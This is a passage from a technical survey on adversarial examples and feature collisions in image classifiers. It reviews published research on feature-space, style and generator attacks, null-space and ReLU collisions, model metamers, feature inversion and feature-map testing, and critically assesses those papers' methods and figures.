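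The tie also suggests that the hidden layers held few usable weaknesses that PGD had missed on CIFAR-10. If most of the extra errors in the tails had corresponded to permitted pictures, an attack that aimed for them should have done much better than PGD. In support of this reading, the attack worked best at layers close to the pixels (the first on MNIST and CIFAR-100, the second on CIFAR-10), where matching a target is presumably easiest. For training, by contrast, the most useful CIFAR-10 layer was the eleventh. But a deeper target is also harder to search for, so the attack may have missed permitted pictures that match one.

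It is unclear why latent adversarial training made the network more robust to pixel attacks if many of the feature changes it used are ones that pixel attacks can't produce. Perhaps enough of them overlap with changes that pixel attacks can produce. Or perhaps the training makes the tail less sensitive to feature changes in general, including those, as Park and Lee's penalty would suggest. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

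### Changing a picture's style

Limiting each pixel's change to 8/255 is a convenient way to keep the true class fixed, but it excludes many larger changes that also preserve it. For example, warmer light can shift most pixels in a photograph of a dog by far more than eight brightness steps, and the photograph still shows a dog. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) built an attack from changes of this kind in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*.

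They borrowed an idea from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the manner of another. Take the feature maps that an image network computes from a picture. The pattern within each map carries most of the content (where things are and what shape they have), while the map's mean and standard deviation carry the style, such as overall colour tone and contrast. The attack changes those two numbers in each channel and leaves the pattern alone. An activation B in a channel with mean μ becomes

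a × (B − μ) + b × μ

where a scales the spread and b scales the mean. In an untargeted attack both factors have to stay between 1/1.5 and 1.5, and in a targeted one between 1/2 and 2.

A map with the values 0, 2 and 4 has a mean of 2. Raising its spread by half gives −1, 2 and 5. The feature maps come from the first part of VGG-19, an older image network, cut just after a ReLU, which never outputs negative values, so no picture can produce the −1. The attack still needs a picture, so a decoder, a second network that turns feature maps back into pixels, produces one whose features are close to those requested. Xu and colleagues trained the decoder on pairs of images from the same class to produce a picture with the content of one image and the style of the other. During the attack, they searched for the factors a and b that made the target network err, with a penalty whenever the decoded picture's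 features differed from the requested ones.

| Defended model | No attack | PGD | Decoder alone | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 77.84% | 41.43% | 77.35% | 7.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.97% | 54.02% | 84.01% | 8.64% |
| Feature denoising, ImageNet | 51.25% | 12.50% | 54.00% | 1.25% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy. Feature denoising adds filters to the hidden layers of an adversarially trained network. Decoding a picture without changing its style barely affected accuracy, so the style changes caused the errors. These changes were large when measured in pixels. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 distance was 4.08, compared with 1.51 for PGD, and the largest change to a single value was 0.27 of the full range, compared with 0.03 for PGD.

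Xu and colleagues found that the two attacks were about equally far from the original in feature space, at 43.4 for style and 41.7 for PGD. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they measured distances in VGG-19's feature space but attacked other networks. Before measuring, they also subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, the two quantities the style attack edits. A perfect style change would therefore have a distance of zero, so the 43.4 mostly reflects what the decoder failed to preserve. Decoding alone accounted for a distance of 25.1.

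The researchers showed 110 people pairs of original and altered pictures for three seconds each and asked which was more realistic. On average, people chose the altered picture 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. This is good evidence that the altered pictures look natural. It doesn't show that they still belong to their original class, because the participants didn't name the objects. That claim relies on the changes being mild.

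Training against one kind of change gave little protection from the other. On a ResNet-18 trained with PGD, the PGD attack succeeded on 44.2% of pictures and the style attack on 94.0%. When the network was trained on style attacks instead, the style attack still succeeded on 73.3% and PGD on 92.7%. Xu and colleagues call this study preliminary and suggest that training against style changes may be inherently harder.

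### Changing single features within bounds

The style attack adjusts only two values per channel, so it can't alter a local shape or pattern. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, a later paper by three of the attack's designers (Xu, Tao and Zhang), lets each hidden activation change separately, within the quantile bounds described in the previous section.

The attack uses two networks, a *target* classifier to fool and a *reference* network with the hidden layer where the bounds apply. The attacker feeds the picture to both and changes its pixels to raise the target's loss while keeping the reference's activations within bounds. A penalty based on how much of its allowed change each activation has used enforces the bounds. For example, an activation that may rise by 2 and has risen by 1 has used half. The penalty raises this fraction to a fixed power, so it stays small at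 first and grows steeply near the limit. A hard limit would cause problems because a ReLU unit that switches on during the search can jump past it.

The researchers based their attack's budget on the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. They ran BIM with a pixel limit of about 10/255, recorded how far the hidden activations moved in their distributions, and set the budget to a percentage of that movement. They tested their attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and counted it as a success if the true label dropped out of the network's top five. "Largest quantile shift" in the table is the biggest move by any activation at the most affected of three hidden positions, so 0.09 means that no activation moved past more than 9% of its values on the training pictures.

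| Attack | Success | L2 pixel distance | Largest pixel change | Largest quantile shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 58% | 14.49 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Quantile budget 10% | 61% | 6.65 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Quantile budget 20% | 86% | 15.43 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Quantile budget 50% | 98% | 27.08 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

With the smallest budget, the bounded attack fooled the network slightly more often than BIM. It moved no activation by more than a tenth of its range, while BIM moved some activation across almost its whole range, so an attack evidently does not need large changes to individual features to succeed. The bounded attack's pixel changes were also smaller in total than BIM's but more concentrated, because they mostly follow shapes already in the picture. With budgets of 20% and above, its pixel changes were no longer smaller than BIM's in either norm.

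Xu and colleagues found that a reference network separate from the target usually worked best. But limiting how far features move in the reference doesn't guarantee a limit on how far they move in the target. The result is therefore evidence that small changes to one network's content features are enough to fool another network. It is direct evidence of how fragile the target's tail is only when the reference and target are the same network.

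They also compared their method with a two-step search like the Latent Attack's, which fixes a feature target and then looks for pixels that match it. The two-step search didn't work well under strict internal bounds. Searching for the error while respecting the bounds kept the internal changes about ten times smaller. This is another reason not to treat the Latent Attack's near-tie as a measure of every feature change that pixels can produce.

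People judged these images too, choosing which of two pictures looked unreal. They mistook images made with a 40% budget for the real one 36% of the time, and these images fooled the network in 97% of cases. BIM images that looked about as natural, made with half the earlier pixel limit, fooled the network in only 37% of cases.

### Editing the layers of a generator

One can also change the hidden features of an image generator instead of the classifier's. Any change then produces an image, but that image may shift the classifier's features a little or a lot.

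Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, split the generator at an intermediate layer and add a perturbation there. Perturbing the first intermediate layer changed a bird's chest colour, its beak and the background. At the third layer, the changes were close to ordinary pixel noise.

To make a classifier label a dog as broccoli, their search, unlike most others, starts from a picture that the classifier already labels as broccoli and moves its features towards the dog's. If a step would cross back over the decision boundary, the search tries points closer to the last misclassified one until it finds another that the classifier gets wrong. Every picture along the way is therefore misclassified, and the method needs no perturbation budget. Its success rate is not meaningful, so results should be compared by how close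 the picture gets to the original.

On 90 MNIST digits, the average L2 distance in an untargeted generator attack was 15.28, about twice the 7.85 of a standard pixel attack. Against Mądry and colleagues' robust network, the figures were 22.78 and 17.36, about 30% apart. Adversarial training therefore forced both attacks to make larger changes, but the increase was greater for the pixel attack. The ImageNet results are illustrations, since Čermák and Adam picked the animal photographs by hand. The method can also only start from images that its generator can produce.

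The more recent *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changes the codes of a much larger model, the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of codes, and its decoder turns the codes back into a picture. The attacker adjusts the codes until the decoded picture fools a *surrogate*, a classifier to which the attacker has full access, and then tries the picture on other classifiers. To keep the attack working when the image is prepared differently, every step averages the surrogate's loss over random resizing and cropping. Every tenth step also blurs the accumulated change to the codes.

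Images made with a ResNet-50 as surrogate fooled nine networks, including the surrogate itself, 89.9% of the time on average. With two other surrogates, the averages were 92.4% and 98.4%. The ResNet-50 images fooled ViT-B/16, a transformer with a very different design, 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best competing method. Success rates against adversarially trained models ranged from 57.6% to 74.4%, depending on the surrogate. Shaar and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the decoder, which produces smooth, large-scale changes. Networks of different designs seem to be more alike in their sensitivity to such changes than in their sensitivity to fine noise.

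The attack's stated limit is a change of 16/255 per pixel value, but the attack enforces this only with a penalty, so images may exceed it. The paper also reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 22.3. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −20 × log₁₀ of the root-mean-square change, so it could not fall below 24.0 if every change stayed within 16/255. An average of 22.3 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20/255. At least some of the images therefore exceed the limit, and attacks that keep strictly to 16/255 are more tightly constrained than this one.

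The modified images don't pass for originals either. Eight viewers looked at images one at a time and labeled each as original or modified. They labeled 91.5% of clean images as original, but only 19.0% of images from this attack. Shaar and colleagues treat this small study as only a rough indication. Viewers labeled 57.0% of images from a rival diffusion-based method as original, but those images transferred much less well. Using a generator made this attack's changes smoother and more transferable, but not hard to see.

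### Stability of features as a measure of robustness

If small feature changes can cause errors, it seems natural to judge a defence by how far an attack moves the features. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares this distance with robust accuracy in 48 small networks trained on MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training, and the rest had one of three kinds of adversarial training at one of five budgets.

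Their main measure, *normalised displacement*, is the average distance between the features of a clean picture and those of its attacked version, divided by the median distance between the features of two clean pictures. A value of 0.2 means that the attack moved pictures, on average, a fifth of the typical distance between two clean ones. The division removes the effect of rescaling a whole layer. They also counted how often the clean picture was still among the ten clean pictures nearest to its attacked version.

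Ranking the defences by lost accuracy and by feature displacement gave opposite results. The networks trained on what the paper calls the L-infinity attack lost the least accuracy when each network faced the attack it had trained on, but their features moved the most of the three defended groups. At the largest attack budget, their features moved by 0.233 on average, and only 30% of the attacked pictures still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours.

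Most of this conflict arises because the networks that looked most robust faced a much weaker attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full ε, while the study's L-infinity attack scales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches ε. With a gradient of (4, 2, −1) and ε = 8, FGSM changes the pixels by (8, 8, −8) and the L-infinity attack changes them by (8, 4, −2). Both attacks stay within the same limit, but at the middle budget the average L2 size of the changes was 0.16 for the L-infinity attack and 0.67 for FGSM.

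The disagreement between accuracy loss and displacement largely disappears when all the networks are attacked in the same way. Under FGSM at the largest budget, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points for the FGSM-trained networks, 41 for the L2-trained, 72 for the L-infinity-trained and 86 for the undefended. Displacement was also smaller for the FGSM-trained networks (0.206) than for the L-infinity-trained (0.300) and undefended ones (0.414). The measures still differ in degree, since training on the weak L-infinity attack reduced displacement by more than a quarter relative to the undefended networks but reduced accuracy loss by only about a sixth.

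Ismalej and colleagues computed these distances after compressing the 64 activations of the last hidden layer to three coordinates, which probably exaggerates the disruption. In the original 64 dimensions, even the undefended networks kept about 87% of the pictures near their clean versions under FGSM at the second-largest budget. The networks were also tiny, and the attacks took a single step. A more basic limitation is that displacement measures how far the features moved, but not whether they crossed the tail's decision boundary. A short move can therefore cause an error when a longer one that stays on the right side of the boundary does not.

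## Different images with the same hidden features

A neural network can map two images to nearly the same hidden features even when people see different things in them. An attacker can exploit this by altering one image slightly until its features match those of another, or by altering an image heavily without changing its features.

### Feature adversaries

Most attacks aim at a wrong label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at another picture's features instead. Their attack starts from a *source* picture x_s and a *guide* picture x_g, and looks for a picture x that solves

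minimise ‖h(x) − h(x_g)‖₂², subject to ‖x − x_s‖∞ < δ

The result, a *feature adversary*, stays within δ of the source at every pixel, while its features are as close as possible to the guide's. The objective uses no labels. When δ was 10 of the 255 brightness steps, the changes were hardly visible and contained no recognisable trace of the guide.

The main experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and its layer FC7, which has 4,096 activations. Across 100 random pairs of pictures, the network never gave the altered picture the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Several other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

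To measure how close the features came, Sabour and colleagues divided the feature-space distance between the altered picture and the guide by the distance between the source and the guide. At FC7 the average ratio was 0.32 for δ = 5 and 0.12 for δ = 10. At the second convolutional layer it was 0.66 for δ = 10, so early-layer features are much harder to imitate. In 71% of the pairs, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in FC7's feature space.

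The tail receives features typical of the guide and gives the answer that would be right for the guide, so it isn't necessarily fragile. The fault lies in the head, which is expansive at the source and gives the altered picture nearly the same features as the guide. The target features are reachable, since the guide itself produces them, and the search showed that an unrelated picture can nearly produce them too. In the same tests, ordinary label attacks produced features that were separate from those of nearby natural pictures. A defence that looks for unusual features would therefore have more trouble with feature adversaries.

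The cause is less clear. Sabour and colleagues ran the same search with the head replaced by its linear approximation at the source, and the distance ratio never fell below 0.8. A single linear approximation therefore doesn't explain the effect, although the successful search also used gradients, which it recomputed at every step. Untrained networks with random orthogonal weights also had the weakness, again with a ratio of 0.12 at FC7, which suggests that the architecture contributes.

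For some handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, the method needed changes so large that the guide became visible. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered pictures on average, but usually did not assign them the guide's class, so each match is largely specific to one network.

### Changes that a layer cannot register

A large change can also leave the features exactly where they were. The simplest case is a layer with fewer outputs than inputs and the weights

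W = [1 0 1; 0 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The layer turns (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃), so the inputs (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1) both give (3, 3). Their difference, (1, 1, −1), gives (0, 0). Adding any multiple of it to any input leaves the output unchanged, and every later layer then computes the same thing too.

The changes that a matrix turns into zero form its *null space*. The number of dimensions in the null space, the *nullity*, is the number of inputs minus the number of independent rows, here 3 − 2 = 1. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, turned this into a method, the *Null-space search*. It computes a vector φ in the null space of the first layer's weights and adds a multiple of it to the picture:

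x′ = x + βφ

The search needs no gradients or target. With a large β, people can no longer recognise the picture, but in exact arithmetic the network's features don't change. On a computer, rounding leaves a tiny difference.

The preprint claimed that collisions are inevitable if a trainable layer at any depth has fewer outputs than inputs. The published version, *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026), restricts the theorem to the first layer. At a deeper layer, a null vector φ yields a collision only if some image x′ produces the changed features, h(x′) = h(x) + φ, which is the reachability condition again. At the first layer, the features are the pixels themselves, so x + φ meets the condition as long as its pixel values are valid.

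Six of the ten classifiers examined have a null space in the first layer. VGG-16 is among the four that don't. Its first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, more than enough for any change in a patch's 27 numbers to change the filters' output.

Counting ignored directions is harder for convolutions with larger filters, because their patches can overlap. ResNet-50's first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 147 numbers, and the paper lists 84 directions that these filters ignore. But a pattern that the filters ignore in one patch may change their output in an overlapping patch. The whole layer turns the 150,528 numbers of a standard ImageNet picture into 802,816 activations, so counting dimensions does not show that two different pictures must produce the same activations. The paper avoids this problem by counting each patch's inputs separately, even when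 patches share them.

The argument works better for vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches that don't overlap. The small model DeiT-Tiny reduces each patch from 768 numbers to 192. That leaves 576 directions per patch in which a picture can change without affecting the network.

### Changes that ReLU discards

ReLU also causes collisions, because it turns every negative sum into zero. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, worked out which inputs share a target's features at a ReLU layer. Units that are positive for the target must have the same weighted sum as they do for the target, while the sums of the other units only have to be at or below zero. The inputs that meet these conditions form a *polytope*, a flat-sided region that may contain infinitely many inputs. One of their networks, for MNIST digits, has 784 input pixels and 256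 units in its first layer. Even if all 256 units were positive, the inputs could still vary in 528 dimensions without changing the features.

To find such a region, they searched for pictures that keep the positive units close to their target values while pushing one other unit as far below zero as possible. Each choice of that other unit gives one corner of the region, and any blend of the corners is also in it. The search allows small mismatches, so the collisions are approximate.

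A search that started from a different digit found five images whose hidden features match those of a 7, although people wouldn't read them as 7s. The network labelled all 2,000 random blends of these images as 7, with a confidence that rounded to 1.0. VGG-16 gave similar results on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues raised an objection to their own work. The corners of one region look much alike, and a network may not need to distinguish images that people can't tell apart. In response, they built pictures only from patches of real photographs, which made the differences easier to see. One picture, assembled from a photograph of a church, collided with a picture of a cleaver. All 2,000 blends received the cleaver label, with a probability of about 0.80. These tests checked labels and confidence, not the distance between features, so they are better evidence that the network's outputs match than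 that its hidden features do.

### Information the classifier leaves unused

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a second kind of error alongside the familiar one. An *invariance-based adversarial example* is a picture x′ that gives the same activations as a picture x, at a chosen layer or at the logits, although a person would put the two in different classes. The two pictures can be any distance apart. One misclassified picture can be an example of both errors. For instance, a feature adversary made from a dog with a truck as its guide is an ordinary adversarial example because it differs only slightly from the original dog picture. It is also nearly an invariance-based example for the truck, because its features are almost the same as the truck's but a person would still see a dog.

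To study the second error without a search, they built a classifier that can run backwards. It has as many outputs as inputs. On ImageNet the first 1,000 outputs are the logits, z_s, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. If F is the network, then

x′ = F⁻¹(z_s from picture A, z_n from picture B)

is a picture with exactly the logits of A. It looked like B. The network's top-choice error was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%, so a poor classifier isn't the explanation. A gradient search produced approximate versions of the same failure in ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

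Each hidden layer of the reversible network can be inverted, so it never gives two different inputs the same features. Collisions arise only when the classifier doesn't use the outputs z_n. A test on artificial data, in which the task was to distinguish two spheres in 100 dimensions with radii of 1 and 10, confirmed that these unused outputs can contain information needed for the task. The network classified every test point correctly, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing their classification. A second classifier, which they trained on z_n alone, didn't have this weakness.

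They blame the standard training loss, cross-entropy. Once a few features predict the label well, using the others does little to reduce the loss. Their alternative adds a second classifier that predicts the class from z_n, and trains the network to make that classifier fail, which pushes information about the class into the logits. They prove that this works under an altered data distribution, but they assume that training has removed all class information from z_n and that the alteration doesn't put any back.

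### Model metamers

Whether a collision is an error depends on how people see the pictures, so checking for errors requires human viewers. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A *model metamer* is a synthetic stimulus whose activations at one stage of a network match those of a natural picture or sound.

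To make one, they

1. recorded a natural picture's activations at the chosen stage;
2. started from random noise;
3. changed the noise by gradient descent until its activations matched the recorded ones;
4. kept the result only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of natural pictures and the network assigned both to the same class.

Generating a metamer is a form of feature inversion, the reconstruction of a picture from its features. Feather and colleagues showed participants a natural picture or a metamer and asked them to choose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They asked for the category rather than whether two pictures looked identical because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to recognising an object. If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should recognise its metamers.

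A metamer is an image or sound generated to produce nearly the same activations as an original at a chosen stage of a network. Twenty-two people judged metamers from five standard ImageNet networks, and 21 judged metamers from five networks with larger training sets. For all ten networks, people's recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the originals. Twenty listeners, choosing from 793 words, had the same trouble with metamers from two speech networks. Poor matches between activations don't explain these failures, since the activations often correlated almost perfectly and the remaining mismatch didn't predict which metamers people failed to recognise.

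Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too, and the ones they recognised best were largely those that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made to match several networks at once are easier for people to recognise. Late-layer metamers of single networks, including those of a vision transformer, remained unrecognisable.

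### Connected inputs

Colliding images can form continuous paths. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for such paths among pictures that a network assigns to one class with high confidence. They gradually blended one photograph of a jackfruit, A, into another, C. The loss for "jackfruit" peaked partway through, at a picture B. They changed B by a few per cent of its brightness range until the loss was low again, producing B′. The loss then stayed below 0.001 along the path from A to B′ to C, which means the network gave "jackfruit" a probability of at least 99.9%, except at small bumps that they could remove in the same way.

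Such a path is weaker evidence than a collision, because only the probability of one class stays constant along it and the hidden features may vary. The search for B′ also resembles an adversarial attack, so the added pattern may cause the label of some images on the path.

An adversarial example can also be connected to a real picture of its wrong class, but the loss rises higher along the straight path between them than between two real pictures. Averaged over 5,000 pairs of each kind, the peak loss was 2.27 between two real pictures and 5.82 between a real picture and an adversarial one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 10% and 0.3% for the shared class. Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to detect adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, their detector identified examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes, with 93.7% accuracy, compared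 with 86.8% for the best competing detector. Against the one-step fast gradient sign method, its accuracy was only 69.8%, compared with 99.6% for the best competing detector.

### When a collision is a security flaw

Every ordinary image classifier has collisions, which are different images that produce the same output. A continuous function from many dimensions to fewer must give some inputs the same output, and an ImageNet classifier reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 logits. Much of this merging is desirable, since a dog's position in the image shouldn't change its class. A collision is an error when people would put the images in different classes, or in no class at all, and a security flaw when someone gains by submitting one of them.

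Ozbulak and colleagues make the broader claim that collisions make the adversarial risk worse than previously thought. They applied the Null-space search to adversarial examples from PGD and got further examples within the same pixel limit. But each new example is made from a picture that already fools the network, and the network gives it the same wrong answer. The extra copies might help an attacker evade a list of known adversarial pictures, but they don't increase the number of photographs that an attacker can get misclassified. Ozbulak and colleagues leave it to a future study to determine whether networks with larger null spaces are easier to attack.

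Their more practical example is LPIPS, a widely used score that compares two pictures by their features in a network. A picture whose features match the original's gets a score of zero, meaning "identical", even if it is badly distorted. Comparing the pixels reveals the distortion. Face recognition is similarly vulnerable, because many systems compare a photograph's features with stored ones. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) includes the method of Sabour and colleagues among the attacks it considers. Metamers that look like noise are less useful to an attacker when a person also sees the picture.

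Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove these errors. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that it produced the largest improvement in how well people recognised metamers, though a gap remained. But a follow-up led by Jacobsen, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), found that adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones, even within the usual kind of limit on pixel changes. The training pushes the network to give the same answer for every picture within that limit, so if some of those pictures really belong to another class, the network learns to ignore the difference. The two findings are compatible because the metamer test starts from noise, while the attack starts from a recognisable picture. Adversarial training may make a network better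 at telling meaningless patterns from real images but also more likely to ignore small changes that matter.

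## Stimuli that drive, disrupt or replace a feature map

Researchers probe a feature map in three ways. They *drive* it by computing an image, usually starting from random noise, that makes the map respond strongly or take chosen values. They *disrupt* it by slightly altering a real image so that the map changes as much as possible. They *replace* it by writing new values into the layer while the network runs.

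A change in the network's answer means something different depending on whether a feature map is driven, disrupted or replaced. A picture made to drive a map usually has no true class, so its label can't be wrong and shows only that the pattern is enough to produce that label. A picture made to disrupt a map stays within a perturbation budget around a real picture, so a wrong label makes it an adversarial example. But the altered pixels also change other maps, which may cause the error. Replacing a map changes nothing else in its layer, so a new answer proves that the later layers depend on that map, but not that any picture could produce the replacement values.

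### Driving a map

*Activation maximisation* searches for the picture that maximises one chosen activation while the network's weights stay fixed. The search needs a limit on pixel values because some activations otherwise have no maximum. For example, the filter [1, −1] from the first section gives 1 for a white pixel (value 1) next to a black one (value 0), but it would give 1,000 if the first pixel's value were 1,000. Even with a limit, fine noise tends to obscure anything recognisable in the picture.

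Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, therefore add two penalties, or *regularisers*, and look for the picture x that solves

minimise R_range(x) + R_TV(x) − (C / Z) · hᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ is the chosen activation, C sets its weight relative to the penalties, and Z rescales it by the highest value it reaches on a large set of real images. To drive a whole map, one can replace hᵢ with the sum of the map's activations.

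R_range bounds the pixels with a hard limit and a penalty that grows with the sixth power of a pixel's intensity, because with the hard limit alone many pixels end up at the limit. R_TV, for *total variation*, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3 and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 a penalty of 1, so the search tends towards larger patches. The gradual row 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 has a penalty of only ⅓, so the search also blurs edges. Without squaring, the sharp and gradual edges would have the same penalty, but in the researchers' tests this produced isolated spikes.

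The search works as follows.

1. Start from random noise.
2. Shift the picture by a few pixels in a random direction (*jitter*) and run it through the network up to the chosen layer.
3. Compute the objective and its gradient at every pixel.
4. Move each pixel against its gradient, with a step size that adapts to that pixel's recent gradients.
5. Put any pixel outside the permitted range back at the nearest permitted value.
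6. Repeat about 300 times.

Jitter gives larger and crisper shapes, for example when the search drives AlexNet's output for "tree frog". The picture therefore depends on the regularisers as well as the network.

### Recovering a picture from its features

*Feature inversion* uses the same search with a different goal. Instead of making one activation large, it looks for a picture whose features match those of a given picture x₀. The activation term becomes

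C · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖² / ‖h(x₀)‖²

The search again starts from noise, so everything it recovers about x₀ comes from the feature vector or the regularisers. This kind of search produced the metamers in the previous section.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 images. When they put enough weight, C, on matching the original's features, the error stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers. This error is a ratio of squares, so an error of 10% leaves a distance of about 32% of the feature vector's length. Even so, with a suitable C for each layer, the network assigned more than 80% of the reconstructions to the original's class in most cases.

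Images reconstructed from the first few layers were almost identical to the photograph. Those from later convolutional layers kept the photograph's details but were increasingly blurred. Those from the last layers before the output contained similar parts in new arrangements, sometimes with several copies of an animal at different sizes. The researchers conclude that these last layers represent the original and a number of scrambled versions as equivalent, so the scrambled versions are approximate feature collisions.

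Inversion makes sense only if some picture can produce the target features. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe a case where usually none can. Older vision systems described a picture by the directions of its edges and scored that description against a template of learned weights. The template contains negative numbers, which a description never does, and even after those are set to zero, usually no picture matches it. Activation maximisation still works here because it only requires a score that can be increased.

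### Disrupting every layer at once

Inversion can also show how much of a picture's content survives an attack. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) inverted a late layer of Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, for pictures altered by PGD. The reconstructions looked much like those of the clean pictures, so PGD can evidently change the label without erasing the content from the hidden layers.

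Their *Feature Disruptive Attack* aims at the hidden layers instead. At each position in a layer, it takes the mean of the clean picture's activations across channels. It treats activations above the mean as supporting the current answer and those below it as not supporting it. Then it changes the pixels, within an L-infinity limit, to raise the sum over all layers of

log ‖activations that started below the mean‖₂ − log ‖activations that started above it‖₂

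Suppose a layer has one position and four channels, with activations 8, 4, 1 and 1. The mean is 3.5, so the first two count as support. Their length is √80 and the length of the other two is √2, which gives a score of −1.84. If the attack changes the activations to 2, 1, 4 and 8, the score rises to 1.39. The researchers acknowledge that not every high activation supports the answer, but they found the rule a usable approximation. The attack needs no label, and it computes a separate change for each image, unlike attacks that use a single pattern to mislead a network on most images.

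Ganeshan and colleagues counted changed labels and also ranked all the classes by the network's confidence before and after the attack. If the new label ranked high before the attack, the network has probably confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. If the old label still ranks high afterwards, much of the evidence for it remains. The table gives average ranks for ResNet-152 when each pixel can change by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale.

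| Attack | Labels changed | New label's rank before | Old label's rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the predicted class | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The Feature Disruptive Attack changed slightly fewer labels than ordinary PGD here, but it usually made the network assign the picture to a class much less like the original, and it removed more of the evidence for the original class. On two deeper networks it changed more labels than PGD. On one adversarially trained network, with a perturbation limit of 8, it changed 80.0% of labels, compared with 85.0% for PGD.

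The new attack changed the features more than ordinary PGD did, but the gap varied between networks. Just before the output layer of ResNet-152, the average cosine distance between clean and altered features (0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles) was 0.81 for the new attack and 0.49 for PGD. On Inception-V3 the figures were 0.55 and 0.51, so the two attacks differ less at this later layer than the striking contrast between that network's inverted pictures suggests.

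Stronger evidence comes from a network that uses the features for another task. Show-and-Tell, which captions pictures, started from Inception-V3 and was then trained for two million more steps. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked it with pictures they had computed using only the original Inception-V3. A standard score for agreement with human captions fell from 103.2 to 48.0 under PGD and to 4.9 under the Feature Disruptive Attack, compared with 2.8 for white noise. Small pixel changes can therefore ruin features for tasks that the attacker never targeted. But the attack disturbs all the maps together, so the result doesn't show which ones are responsible.

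### Disrupting one map

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, present DeepFeature, a tool that tests maps one by one. Its *Feature Map Attack* (FMA) looks for a picture x′ that solves

maximise ‖h_c(x′) − h_c(x)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where h_c is the map of channel c. The procedure is PGD with this distance in place of the loss. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because at x itself the distance is zero and so is its gradient.

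The *feature map attack score* (FAS) is the share of correct answers that the attack destroys:

FAS(c) = 1 − (attacked pictures classified correctly) / (clean pictures classified correctly)

If a network gets 80 clean pictures and 20 attacked ones right, the score is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. Computing it requires the true labels. The *feature map vulnerability score* (FVS), which requires no labels, is the average of ‖h_c(x) − h_c(x′)‖² over the test pictures, where x′ can be any altered version of x, such as a rotated or blurred one.

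Huang and colleagues illustrate both scores on LeNet-5, a small network trained on the house numbers in SVHN. Its first layer has six maps. The table gives the FAS after ten attack steps and the FVS for the mildest set of ordinary changes, such as small rotations and shifts in brightness.

| Map | FAS | FVS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.65% | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 44.11% | 1.89 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 3.70% | 4.97 × 10⁻⁸ |
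| 4 | 59.29% | 2.39 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 42.74% | 1.83 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 66.93% | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ |

The network's accuracy on clean pictures is 84.17%. If that is also the baseline here, attacking through map 1 reduces it to about 26%, and attacking through map 3 reduces it to about 81%. The two scores rank the maps in the same order, and Huang and colleagues conclude that FVS can replace FAS when there are no labels.

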